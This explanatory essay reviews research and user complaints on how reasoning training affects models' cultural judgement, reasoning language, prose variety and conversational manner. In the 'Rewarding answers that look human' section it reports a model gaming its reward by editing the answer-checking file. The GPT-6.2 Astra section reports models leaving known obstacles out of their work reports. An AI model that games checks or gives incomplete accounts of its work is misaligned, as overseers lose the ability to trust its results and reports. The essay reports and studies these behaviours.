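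One example shows how reasoning can lead a model away from the local view. Asked to answer as an American whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reasoned about empathy and compassion and concluded that it would not. Most Americans in the survey said they would. Adding a summary of the country's norms to the prompt raised the model's overall score by 2.7 points and the ordinary Qwen assistant's by 2.3, so both could use cultural information that they had not applied by default.

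The closest thing to a direct test is a study of a single Japanese model. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in Japanese, to reason in Japanese. The training started with SFT on mathematics and code, followed by GRPO on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, with some general Japanese requests added near the end.

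| Test | Swallow | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality, written in Japan | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Everyday morality from English-speaking countries, in translation | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 97.9 | 85.8 |

This is a loss in the strict sense. Scores fell on the Western questions as well as the Japanese ones, so Jinnai suspects that social judgement declined generally because the training contained little of it. That is plausible, and it supports the damage view more directly than anything else in this area. But the language of reasoning changed along with the training material, and reasoning in a less practised language could lower the scores by itself. A second training run might also have given different results. Jinnai recommends adding cultural and safety material to reasoning training, which would also be the remedy under the neglect view.

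Answer checking may be poorly suited to cultural judgement in any case. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen 3.5 9B on survey answers with GRPO. When the reward depended mainly on matching one respondent's answer exactly, accuracy rose only from 38.4% to 38.6%. Two people of the same age, sex and country can disagree, so the reward favoured different answers for the same profile. Rewarding answers by how common they were in the country raised accuracy to 47.5%, but the model's answers became far less varied. A model trained this way would describe the typical Nigerian view more accurately but leave out the Nigerians who disagree with it.

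### Thinking in English

Reasoning training has a clearer effect on language. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on questions in eight languages. Two of the larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in one language and answered in another more than 90% of the time. They usually reasoned in English and replied in the user's language, so a user who never opened the reasoning might not notice.

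Tam and colleagues think rewarding models only for correct answers produces this habit. A base model solved competition problems more often when it began in English, and such a reward would strengthen the use of whichever language works best. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language was meant to counter the same pressure.

The researchers tested how the habit affects accuracy by making each model reason in a chosen language, which they did by writing the first word of its reasoning for it. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 for four models.

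| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7 | 85.9 |
| Korean | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Spanish | 88.0 | 72.5 |
| Japanese | 84.9 | 66.3 |
| Telugu | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Swahili | 57.4 | 25.9 |

The loss varied by model, averaging 26.8 points for R1-Distill-Llama-8B but 5.4 for QwQ-32B. Reasoning in the user's language also removed most of the benefit of reasoning. On Japanese questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 80.8 with thinking off, 81.8 with thinking in Japanese, and 89.4 with thinking in English.

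*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) also found that models usually reason better in English, but that they sometimes mistranslate the question and then make errors they would probably have avoided in the original language.

Some training also changes the language of the reply. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 assistants with the s1 reasoning models, which were made from them by SFT on just 1,000 English examples. The assistants answered mathematics questions in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained worked examples in English. The s1 models replied mostly in English, which is a more serious loss for someone who doesn't read English than a few points on any benchmark.

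s1-32B could still reason in widely used languages. Combining several ways of forcing it to use the language of the question hardly changed its accuracy in languages such as French and Japanese, at 90.5% compared with 91.2% in English. In Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.4%. A system prompt telling the model to think and answer only in the user's language did not reliably switch the language on its own. With that prompt, 71.4% of the reasoning was in the right language for the widely used languages and 6.2% for the other four.

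Rewarding a model for using a language works only if the model already uses it sometimes. Jinnai rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 sampled answers had any Japanese in their reasoning. Swallow, which had extra Japanese pretraining, switched completely to reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps.

### Does the language of reasoning affect cultural fit?

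A model might understand Japanese customs better if it reasoned about them in Japanese. Tam and colleagues tested this idea on a harder version of CulturalBench, keeping the questions in English and changing only the language of reasoning. They report average gains in two regions, 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania.

The larger gain, 2.9 points for Australia and New Zealand, can't be due to language, because the "native" opening word there was "Okay", the same word used to start reasoning in English. It must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. If chance alone can produce a gain of 2.9 points, the 1.0-point gain elsewhere is weak evidence that language matters.

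*MET* (2026) found that making Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language, without further training, lowered its score on a test of moral questions from different cultures by 2.17 points on average.

Letting the model choose its reasoning language worked better. Ye and colleagues had each model answer cultural questions twice, once reasoning in English and once in a language associated with the culture, and trained it on whichever answer an LLM judge scored higher. CulturalBench scores rose from 78.2 to 81.6 for Qwen3-14B, but only from 81.3 to 82.0 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B recalled fewer cultural facts per answer, but a larger share of them were correct (55% instead of 49%).

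Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to the choice of reasoning language. But the models were also trained on their own better answers to cultural questions, which could help in any language. Qwen3-32B improved by 1.7 points even with thinking off, when there was no reasoning language to choose.

### A direct test

Researchers could start with one assistant that already converses well in, say, Korean, Japanese and Swahili, and train two copies by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The first copy would be free to reason in any language, and the second would get an extra reward for reasoning in the language of the problem. A third copy would spend the same computing time on everyday conversations in those languages. If training on mathematics itself harms cultural judgement, the first two copies should both get worse at it, even with thinking off. If the harm comes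 from drifting into English while reasoning, the first copy should decline more than the second.

The three parts of cultural competence need separate tests. The researchers could test knowledge with questions like those in BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday facts. According to *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), native speakers wrote BLEnD's questions, and people from the relevant culture answered them. The researchers could test judgement with NormAd's stories, ideally using the answers of many local readers instead of a single correct label, so that a model gets credit for knowing where people disagree.

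Judging language and register requires raters who grew up with them. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a Japanese rater marked how each of 15 translated emails softened a request, for example with a brief apology or a modest remark about the writer's inexperience. Raters from each culture could do the same for replies from the three copies and the original assistant, without knowing which model wrote each reply, and say whether they would send it to their own manager.

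## Does writing become less natural and less varied?

Post-training makes a model's stories better, at least according to LLM judges, but also much more alike. In the Olmo 3 models, most of the loss of variety occurred during SFT, and RLVR on mathematics alone caused almost none. However, reinforcement learning that rewards the stories a judge prefers can make a model's stories very uniform.

### Measuring naturalness and variety

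One test of naturalness is to show a reader two texts written for the same prompt, one by a person and one by a model, and ask which is better. A model that writes as well as people should win half the comparisons. An LLM judge often replaces the reader, although such judges can undervalue human writing, as discussed earlier. Another test compares how often certain habits appear in each group's writing. If half of a model's stories are ominous but only a tenth of people's are, the model's writing is unusual in that respect, even if each story is enjoyable.

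To measure variety, researchers give a model the same prompt several times. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each answer shares with the others, so a lower score means more varied wording. The Vendi Score estimates how many distinct ideas the answers contain by comparing numerical summaries of them. For sixteen answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all completely unrelated. The score is 2 if eight answers tell one story and eight tell an unrelated one, but about 1.3 if the split is fifteen to one.

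Wording and ideas can come apart. Suppose the prompt is about a lighthouse keeper who finds a bottle, and two models each write two openings:

| Model | First opening | Second opening |
|---|---|---|
| A | The keeper unrolled the letter and recognised his own handwriting. | Salt had blurred the ink, but Tomas knew that crooked T. It was his. |
| B | The keeper opened the bottle and found a map. | The keeper opened the bottle and found a tooth. |

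Model A's openings share few words but have the same twist, while Model B's are worded almost identically but could lead to very different stories. A would score as more varied on Self-BLEU, but a reader who wanted a choice of plots would prefer B.

### Variety at each stage of training

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories for each of 500 writing prompts from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. Higher numbers mean more variety.

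| Model | Wording | Meaning | Distinct ideas (Vendi Score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.23 | 0.540 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning model, after SFT | 0.73 | 0.240 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning model, after DPO | 0.83 | 0.205 | 2.6 |
| Reasoning model, after RLVR | 0.80 | 0.199 | 2.6 |
| Chat assistant, after SFT | 0.72 | 0.276 | 3.2 |
| Chat assistant, after DPO | 0.80 | 0.225 | 2.8 |
| Chat assistant, after RLVR | 0.79 | 0.202 | 2.6 |
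| Base model after RLVR on mathematics only | 0.33 | 0.543 | 7.0 |

SFT accounts for 88% of the reasoning model's loss of variety in meaning, and RLVR for about 2%. For the chat assistant, SFT accounts for 78%, DPO (a form of preference training) for 15% and RLVR for 7%. The study covered 15 tasks, including summaries, code and mathematics, and SFT caused most of the reasoning model's loss on every task. The chat assistant's losses varied more by task, and on one set of news summaries DPO removed more than twice as much variety as SFT did. On average, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning from the reasoning model, DPO removed another 4%, and RLVR restored 4%. The chat assistant's average losses were 38% from SFT, 23% from DPO and 5% from RLVR.

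Variety in wording rose while variety in meaning fell, as with model A's lighthouse stories. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that the usual measures of variety count phrasings, so they may not show whether a model has fewer ideas. Here they would have shown an improvement. Some of the rise in wording variety may be because the trained models repeat themselves less within a story, since base models often get stuck in loops.

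The measure of meaning, the Vendi Score, may also understate how much events in the stories differ. Scores on a separate test of whether the stories contradict one another changed little, from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for the finished reasoning model and 1.02 for the assistant.

Some narrowing is also welcome, because it removes bad answers. An LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A program can't check whether a story is good, but it can check answers on some other tasks, and on those Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among the correct answers alone. On IFEval, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it was a narrowing of good answers. On MBPP, a programming test, only 38% remained.

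They attribute the steep loss of variety at SFT to the reasoning model's training examples, which came from only two other models. The chat assistant started from the same SFT checkpoint and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which typically restored about 40% of the lost variety across the tasks. The new examples also left out the reasoning, so the wider range of sources may not fully explain the recovery.

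Those two teachers were reasoning models, so RLVR could have made their writing less varied, and SFT could have passed this on. The last row of the table is evidence against this, because RLVR on mathematics did not reduce the variety of the base model's stories. Their quality also stayed about the same, with the judge preferring the trained model's stories about half the time. But the teachers are larger and probably had much more reinforcement learning, so their stories may have become less varied even though this small model's did not.

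The same study also qualifies the earlier finding that suppressing a model's reasoning does not restore variety. Without reasoning, variety in meaning rose slightly for stories, from 0.199 to 0.245, but doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Errors probably account for much of the increase in the summaries, which tended to get much worse without reasoning.

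### One attempt or many

Much of the evidence that RLVR itself narrows a model comes from mathematics and code, where researchers count the problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

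In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

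Liu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely. They argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model (described in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, 2026). On this view, earlier experiments were too short, or did too little to stop the model from settling on a few kinds of answer.

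*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps reconcile the two sides by following individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it could solve no longer were. The losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when the model has gained new abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved but suggests that RLVR mostly improves reliability on the kinds of problems the base model already solves, and that new abilities are more likely on problems just beyond its reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends letting training narrow the answers to easy problems while preserving variety on borderline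 ones.

It is unclear how much of this applies to prose. Variety matters more to someone who wants a choice of wedding toasts than to someone who needs the answer to an equation, but a loss of variety in one area does not necessarily spread to the other. Karouzos and colleagues tested a copy of the Olmo 3 base model that had been trained by RLVR on code alone. Its variety in meaning was 38% lower than the base model's on a test of reasoning about code, but only 1% lower on stories.

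### Rewarding answers that look human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a reward for manner to RLVR. They train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human answers from those of the model in training. The reward for each answer is then:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, 0 if not) × (the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it)

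A correct program that looks human might get 0.7, while one that looks machine-written might get 0.1. An incorrect program gets 0, however human it looks.

The discriminator continues to learn during training, so any habit the model overuses becomes a sign that the model wrote the story. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's are ominous, an ideal discriminator that knew only the tone would give an ominous story a 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 probability of being human. For a tone found in 10% of human stories but only 2% of the model's, the probability would be 0.83. The reward therefore pushes the model towards tones it uses less often than human writers do.

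Damani and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. On the first, fixing faulty programs, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits were about as small as those of human programmers. RLVR alone also gave high accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to. The second task was an arithmetic game in which the model could cheat by changing the file that checked its answer. Adding the discriminator cut cheating from more than 96% of the time with RLVR alone to 1%, and the model's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

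For the third task, story writing, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 popular stories from Reddit and then applied reinforcement learning. No program can check whether a story is good, so the "verifiable" reward depended on an LLM judge's preference. A story passed if the judge preferred it to a human one for the same prompt. A different judge, GPT-5.5, scored the final results.

The new method raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. The 2% is the score of a model from before reinforcement learning, either the original Llama assistant or its fine-tuned copy. The model trained with RLVR alone scored slightly above 22%, so by this measure RLVR greatly improved the stories.

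But it also made them less varied and less like human writing. GPT-5.5 labelled 15 features of each story, such as genre, pacing and type of ending. The stories from RLVR alone had the narrowest range of features and were the furthest from the human mix. More than half were ominous, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. In one example, the sky turns "an ugly yellow and then black, like the tale of a wound". The stories from SFT alone were unnatural in a different way. They lost coherence and repeated themselves, as when one hero feels his heart swell with joy three times.

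A stronger KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human writing but limited the improvement in quality. Even the strongest penalty tested left the stories less like human writing than the new method did. Damani and colleagues point out that the penalty compares probabilities token by token, while a story's tone depends on the whole text.

These results come from training on a judge's preferences, which resembles preference training more than RLVR on mathematics. They support the damage view only in a broad sense, by showing that a model can become more uniform when it isn't rewarded for variety. The evidence on naturalness is also limited, since no people rated the stories. Even with the new method, GPT-5.5 chose the human story nearly four times out of five.

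Human readers preferred fiction from the model trained in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) to that of the original Qwen3-4B assistant 70.5% of the time. During training, a frozen copy of the original model compared the stories in pairs, at first on a single criterion. The researchers added another criterion every 100 steps, which made it harder for the model to exploit any one of them. They also measured how much output entropy (the unpredictability of the model's word choices) remained after training, and reported 0.93 for this method and 0.73 for training with a fixed list of criteria. The readers did not compare the stories with human writing, so the result shows that the fiction improved but not that it sounds natural, and unpredictable wording does not guarantee varied ideas.

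### Checkable rewards without a loss of variety

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used a program to reward a model's answers to open-ended requests. An LLM first extracts keywords, about 15% of the text, from a good reference answer. The program then rewards a new answer for using those keywords in the same order, and also checks features such as length and formatting. If the reference has the keywords "rest", "fluids" and "doctor", an answer with only "rest" and "doctor" gets two-thirds of the marks for content. The order matters because, when the researchers rewarded keywords in any order, the model learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible.

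Checkable rewards need not make a model's wording more repetitive than ordinary post-training does, even when they reward similarity to a reference. Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each request from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with such a reward. Its Self-BLEU score, which is higher when answers share more wording, was 24.0, compared with 23.9 after training with a reward model and 23.7 for Qwen's own assistant. But Self-BLEU measures only wording, and Qwen's assistant may itself have already lost variety.

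The method also combined well with mathematics. Training on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 open-ended requests averaged 51.9 on mathematics tests, the same as training on 10,000 mathematics problems. The mixed training averaged 30.7 on open-ended tests, compared with 22.6 for mathematics alone and 31.1 for open-ended requests alone. This supports the neglect view, at least for a small model trained from a base model.

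### Separating the causes

The main uncertainty is whether SFT narrows a model's writing because its examples come from only a few sources, or because those sources have been through RLVR. Researchers could test this by having one teacher model answer the same everyday requests before and after RLVR on mathematics, then fine-tuning a fresh copy of a base model on each set of answers. If RLVR is the cause, the model trained on the post-RLVR answers should write less varied stories. If the cause is having a single teacher, both models should narrow about equally, and a third copy trained on answers by many human writers should keep more of its variety.

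A second experiment would start with an assistant that already writes varied, natural prose and train it on mathematics for as long as developers train commercial reasoning models. At each checkpoint, people would compare its stories with human-written ones without knowing which the model wrote. They would also sort the stories for each prompt into groups with the same basic plot, and count only the groups that contain at least one story they would be happy to use. This would show whether the model had lost good ideas or only bad ones. Long conversations need a similar test, because a model can write varied stories and still open every reply the same way.

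## Why users complain about the manner of newer models

Most of the experiments described so far used small or open models. The complaints that started the debate are mainly about commercial products, whose makers keep most details of their training secret. Between September 2024 and November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged several times that people found a new model worse to read or work with. Reasoning training may be one reason, but OpenAI also deliberately reduced flattery, prioritized coding over writing, and trained its models to use fewer words. Some users were also attached to the old products, and satisfied users seldom post.

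### o1-preview and personal writing

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had people compare its answers with GPT-4o's on difficult, open-ended requests, without knowing which model had written which. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language. One of these was "personal writing", for which they preferred GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

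Loyalty to GPT-4o can't easily explain this result, because the raters did not see the models' names. Self-selection can't easily explain it either, because the raters had not come forward to complain. The comparison is therefore better evidence than most of the later evidence, which came from people who knew which model they were using.

Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o doesn't show why o1-preview was weaker at personal writing. GPT-4o was a separate product, not an earlier checkpoint of o1-preview. OpenAI also described o1-preview as an early version and said it was still working to make the model as easy to use as its existing ones. Reasoning training could have harmed the model's personal writing, or OpenAI may not yet have given it enough conversational training.

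Other abilities had not declined. The data company Scale AI ranked o1-preview first for following precise instructions and for fluency in Spanish. The model also complied with 97.6% of the requests in XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's announcement suggests one way that reasoning could affect prose. The company wanted to monitor the model's hidden reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it decided not to train that reasoning to suit users' preferences. But it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers. Unpolished phrasing could carry over with those ideas, much as formal reasoning seemed to stiffen characters' speech in role-play. OpenAI did not report testing whether this happens.

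### GPT-5's cooler tone and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published on August 7, promised better writing, mathematics and coding. Many users found the new model cold. On August 15, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal, and that users would now see phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". Dataconomy (2025) reproduced the announcement and quoted Nick Turley, an OpenAI vice president, who called the first version "just very to the point".

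Part of the change was deliberate. Earlier in 2025, users had complained that ChatGPT flattered them whatever they asked. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to avoid this, and Gizmodo reported that the share of overly flattering replies in the company's tests fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and said it used fewer unnecessary emojis. Someone who had enjoyed the praise would reasonably miss it, but OpenAI removed it by training the model's manner directly, so neither answer-only rewards nor neglect of conversation is needed to explain its loss.

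GPT-5 also gave more unrequested advice than GPT-4.1, as described earlier. Less flattery doesn't explain that increase, because a model can stop flattering people without giving them more advice.

OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone about a week after the launch, and its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Such a quick change would be surprising if reasoning training had destroyed the model's ability to sound friendly. But OpenAI called the changes subtle, and the announcement did not explain how it had made them. It may have retrained the model briefly or only changed its standing instructions.

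GPT-5 also switches automatically between answering quickly and thinking for longer. Some of the cold replies users received might have been quick answers, so the complaints can't show whether thinking before a reply made it colder.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but soon brought it back. It later explained that some paying subscribers preferred the old model's warmth and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new one. The need for more time would arise with almost any sudden replacement, even by a better product. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* stressed how strongly people can become attached to a model, even if they have no delusions about it.

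In February 2026, shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users. The share was higher among people who had the choice, because only paying subscribers could choose an older model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those subscribers.

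Even a corrected figure would be hard to interpret. Some subscribers may have disliked GPT-5 but stayed with the default, and others may have kept GPT-4o because they had built their work around it. Some of GPT-4o's remaining users also blamed something that had little to do with reasoning, the safeguards OpenAI had added to newer models to detect possible health problems and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. Those safeguards were intentional, like the reduction in flattery.

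### Altman's explanation for GPT-5.2's prose

At a meeting with developers in January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. He replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with "limited bandwidth" it sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his remarks.

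Altman's statement is the most direct support for the neglect view from any company. He also expected later models to write better than GPT-4.5 and said that even models meant for coding should write well, which suggests that OpenAI saw the two aims as compatible.

However, all of this is also consistent with the damage view. Altman could have given the same answer if reasoning training had harmed the model's prose and nobody had found time to repair it. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know what went into the training, and OpenAI discloses very little about that. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5.2's training data in one general sentence, which mentions public web pages, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

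GPT-4.5 is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning training, because it differed from GPT-5.2 in purpose as well as in training. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, ten months before GPT-5.2, and promoted it for natural conversation and help with writing. The announcement of GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets, presentations, coding and long projects.

In the same month, OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had led to a better personality and more help with creative ideas in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is compatible with Altman's admission, because a model can be friendlier and still write badly. But "neglect of conversation" is too broad a description, since OpenAI had worked on warmth even though, by Altman's account, it had neglected prose.

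Soon afterwards, on February 10, OpenAI updated the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant, the quicker version of the model. In its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI then listed tone, relevance and conversational flow as the main aims and called them "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". If readers preferred the newer replies without knowing which version wrote them, and reasoning scores did not fall, that would support the view that conversational style had suffered from neglect.

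### Wordy answers in the summer of 2026

By August 2026 the most visible complaint had shifted from curt replies to ornate or difficult language. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) collected a week of posts from Reddit forums about Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. One person complained that half of a reply could be "poetry", with only one relevant point in six. Another had to look up words that Claude used in conversations about specialised professions, and a third kept asking it to rewrite its summaries in simpler language. Some users had gone back to older versions. Users also complained about Gemini's grammar and made-up numbers, which are problems of accuracy more than manner.

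These posts are weak evidence of how common the problem was. The website exists to document the drawbacks of AI, and it extended its search from two days to a week because it had found too few posts. It did include people who disagreed, and it warned that, without controlled tests, it is hard to prove a model has got worse. If a million people use a product and 1% of them would dislike any replacement, a few dozen angry posts could come from those 10,000 people alone.

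Going back to an older model is better evidence of dissatisfaction than only posting a complaint, because it takes some effort and may mean giving up new abilities. But the website had only individual reports of users going back and didn't show how many had done so.

The complaints involved several companies, as we would expect if a shared practice such as reasoning training caused them. But the companies also share other practices, such as using LLM judges, and their customers may have tired of a familiar style. One Claude user reported a decline over about a month without having changed their own approach much. If the model's weights stayed the same during that month, further training can't explain the decline, and a change in the product's instructions or the user's patience would be a more likely cause.

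The change from curt to wordy is hard to explain with a simple version of the view that reasoning training damages conversation. The training could favour curtness in one company's models and wordiness in another's, depending on which habit happened to accompany correct answers. But if it can produce either, the theory is little help in predicting how the next model will sound.

One Reddit user accused the companies of optimising for "sounding intelligent". A program that checks mathematical answers doesn't reward that, but a human rater or an LLM judge might. If the accusation is right, the jargon is more likely to come from training that scores whole answers for quality. Companies would then still be training models for conversation, but in a way that encourages jargon.

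### GPT-6.2 Astra

Test scores and users' opinions differed especially sharply in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, although it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Yet most of the feedback was negative, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who concluded in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Altman had conceded at the launch that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

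People with early access said the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. They also praised Astra for noticing problems other models had missed. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before release and that some reviewers had probably missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That may explain some early reviews, but Mowshowitz still found mostly negative feedback ten days after the launch.

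Only some of these complaints are about conversation. OpenAI offered the models in ChatGPT Work, a product for whole projects, and in Codex, its coding agent. Misreading a request and writing an unclear summary are conversational failures, but repeating the same steps without progress on a coding task is a failure at the task itself, regardless of the model's manner.

OpenAI found that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company listed this decline among the main findings of its safety report, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses it under "Blocker Deception". For example, a model asked to summarise five files, one of which is missing, might summarise the other four without mentioning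 the gap. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce such omissions, so the models can report obstacles but often don't by default.

Results were more favourable on GDPx, an outside test of professional work. Astra scored 37.6% on its measure of alignment, compared with 9.3% for the previous best model, Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz took the result as a reason to distrust such measures. A model can also ask for permission at the right moments and still misunderstand the request.

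### Fewer words to save money

Another possible explanation for Astra's reception is that the models have become harder to work with because they reason too little before they reply. This is almost the opposite of the usual complaint about reasoning.

micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) used data from Agent Duel, its author's system for comparing models on real coding work. In each duel, the analysis compared the number of tokens a model used with the number its opponent used on the same task. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had reasoned about as much as their opponents. Their successors reasoned so much less that both became outliers.

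The p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a drop at least that large, were 0.0064 for Astra's reasoning and 0.00013 for Sol's. For total output length, they were 0.022 for Astra and 0.0055 for Sol. With four tests, a cautious threshold would be 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, which every result meets except the drop in Astra's total output.

OpenAI has been open about wanting shorter outputs. It had already trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results from fewer output tokens. Keverenge reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much per task as its predecessor. Its price per token was 80% of the old price, so it used less than about 42% as many tokens if the mix of tokens stayed the same. The true reduction may be smaller, because OpenAI cut the price of reused input by 60%.

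The reduction does not seem to apply at every setting. Users can choose a model's effort level for each request, and the programmer Simon Willison tested both versions of Astra at three levels by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The costs below come from Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, and the token counts are estimates that assume the whole cost was for output tokens.

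| Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.4 cents, about 3,700 tokens | 11.6 cents, about 2,900 tokens |
| Extra high | 33.9 cents, about 6,800 tokens | 17.7 cents, about 4,400 tokens |
| Maximum | 63.2 cents, about 12,600 tokens | 88.7 cents, about 22,200 tokens |

The new model used fewer tokens at the two lower settings and many more at the highest. One drawing at each setting is a tiny sample, but it suggests that Astra can still reason at length when a user pays for it.

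Neither the duels nor the drawings show that shorter reasoning caused the complaints. The connection is plausible, because a model that reasons less might skip working out what the user meant, or leave out the background that makes a summary readable. A simple test would be to give Astra the same requests at several effort settings and have people rate the replies without knowing the setting. If higher effort made the model much easier to work with, cost-cutting would be a good explanation, but if it made no difference, the cause would more likely be training that affects every setting.

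Even a clear result would not fully rule out reasoning training as a cause, because developers can teach a model to be brief by adding a length penalty to the same reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems. The cause would then be the penalty rather than the reward for correct answers, and a developer could relax the penalty without giving up reasoning training.

### What companies would have to publish

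All of these are complaints about generational decline. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show whether any of the models also did worse than its own earlier checkpoint. To identify the cause, a company would need to publish four things:

- Blind human ratings of each checkpoint, with separate scores for tone, clarity and understanding of the request. DeepSeek published benchmark scores for R1's intermediate models, so there is a precedent, although its tests did not cover long conversations.
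- The order of the training stages, the computing time spent on each, and what each one rewarded or penalised, including flattery and length.
- A dated list of changes to the product's standing instructions, its default effort setting, and the rules that decide when it thinks before replying.
- The share of people who choose each model when the company offers the old and new versions side by side, with separate figures for new and long-standing users.

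If ratings of a model's conversation fell while it was training only on mathematics and code, that would strongly support the view that reasoning training damages conversation. If the ratings held steady then but rose less during conversational training than the previous model's had, neglect of conversation would be a more likely explanation. A fall during training against flattery would suggest that developers changed the model's manner deliberately, and some users may prefer the result. If long-standing users chose the old version by name but rated the new one as highly in blind comparisons, loyalty would explain much of their preference.

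Even if several causes affected a single model, the ratings would still show roughly how much each stage had contributed. A company could publish them without releasing its weights or training data.

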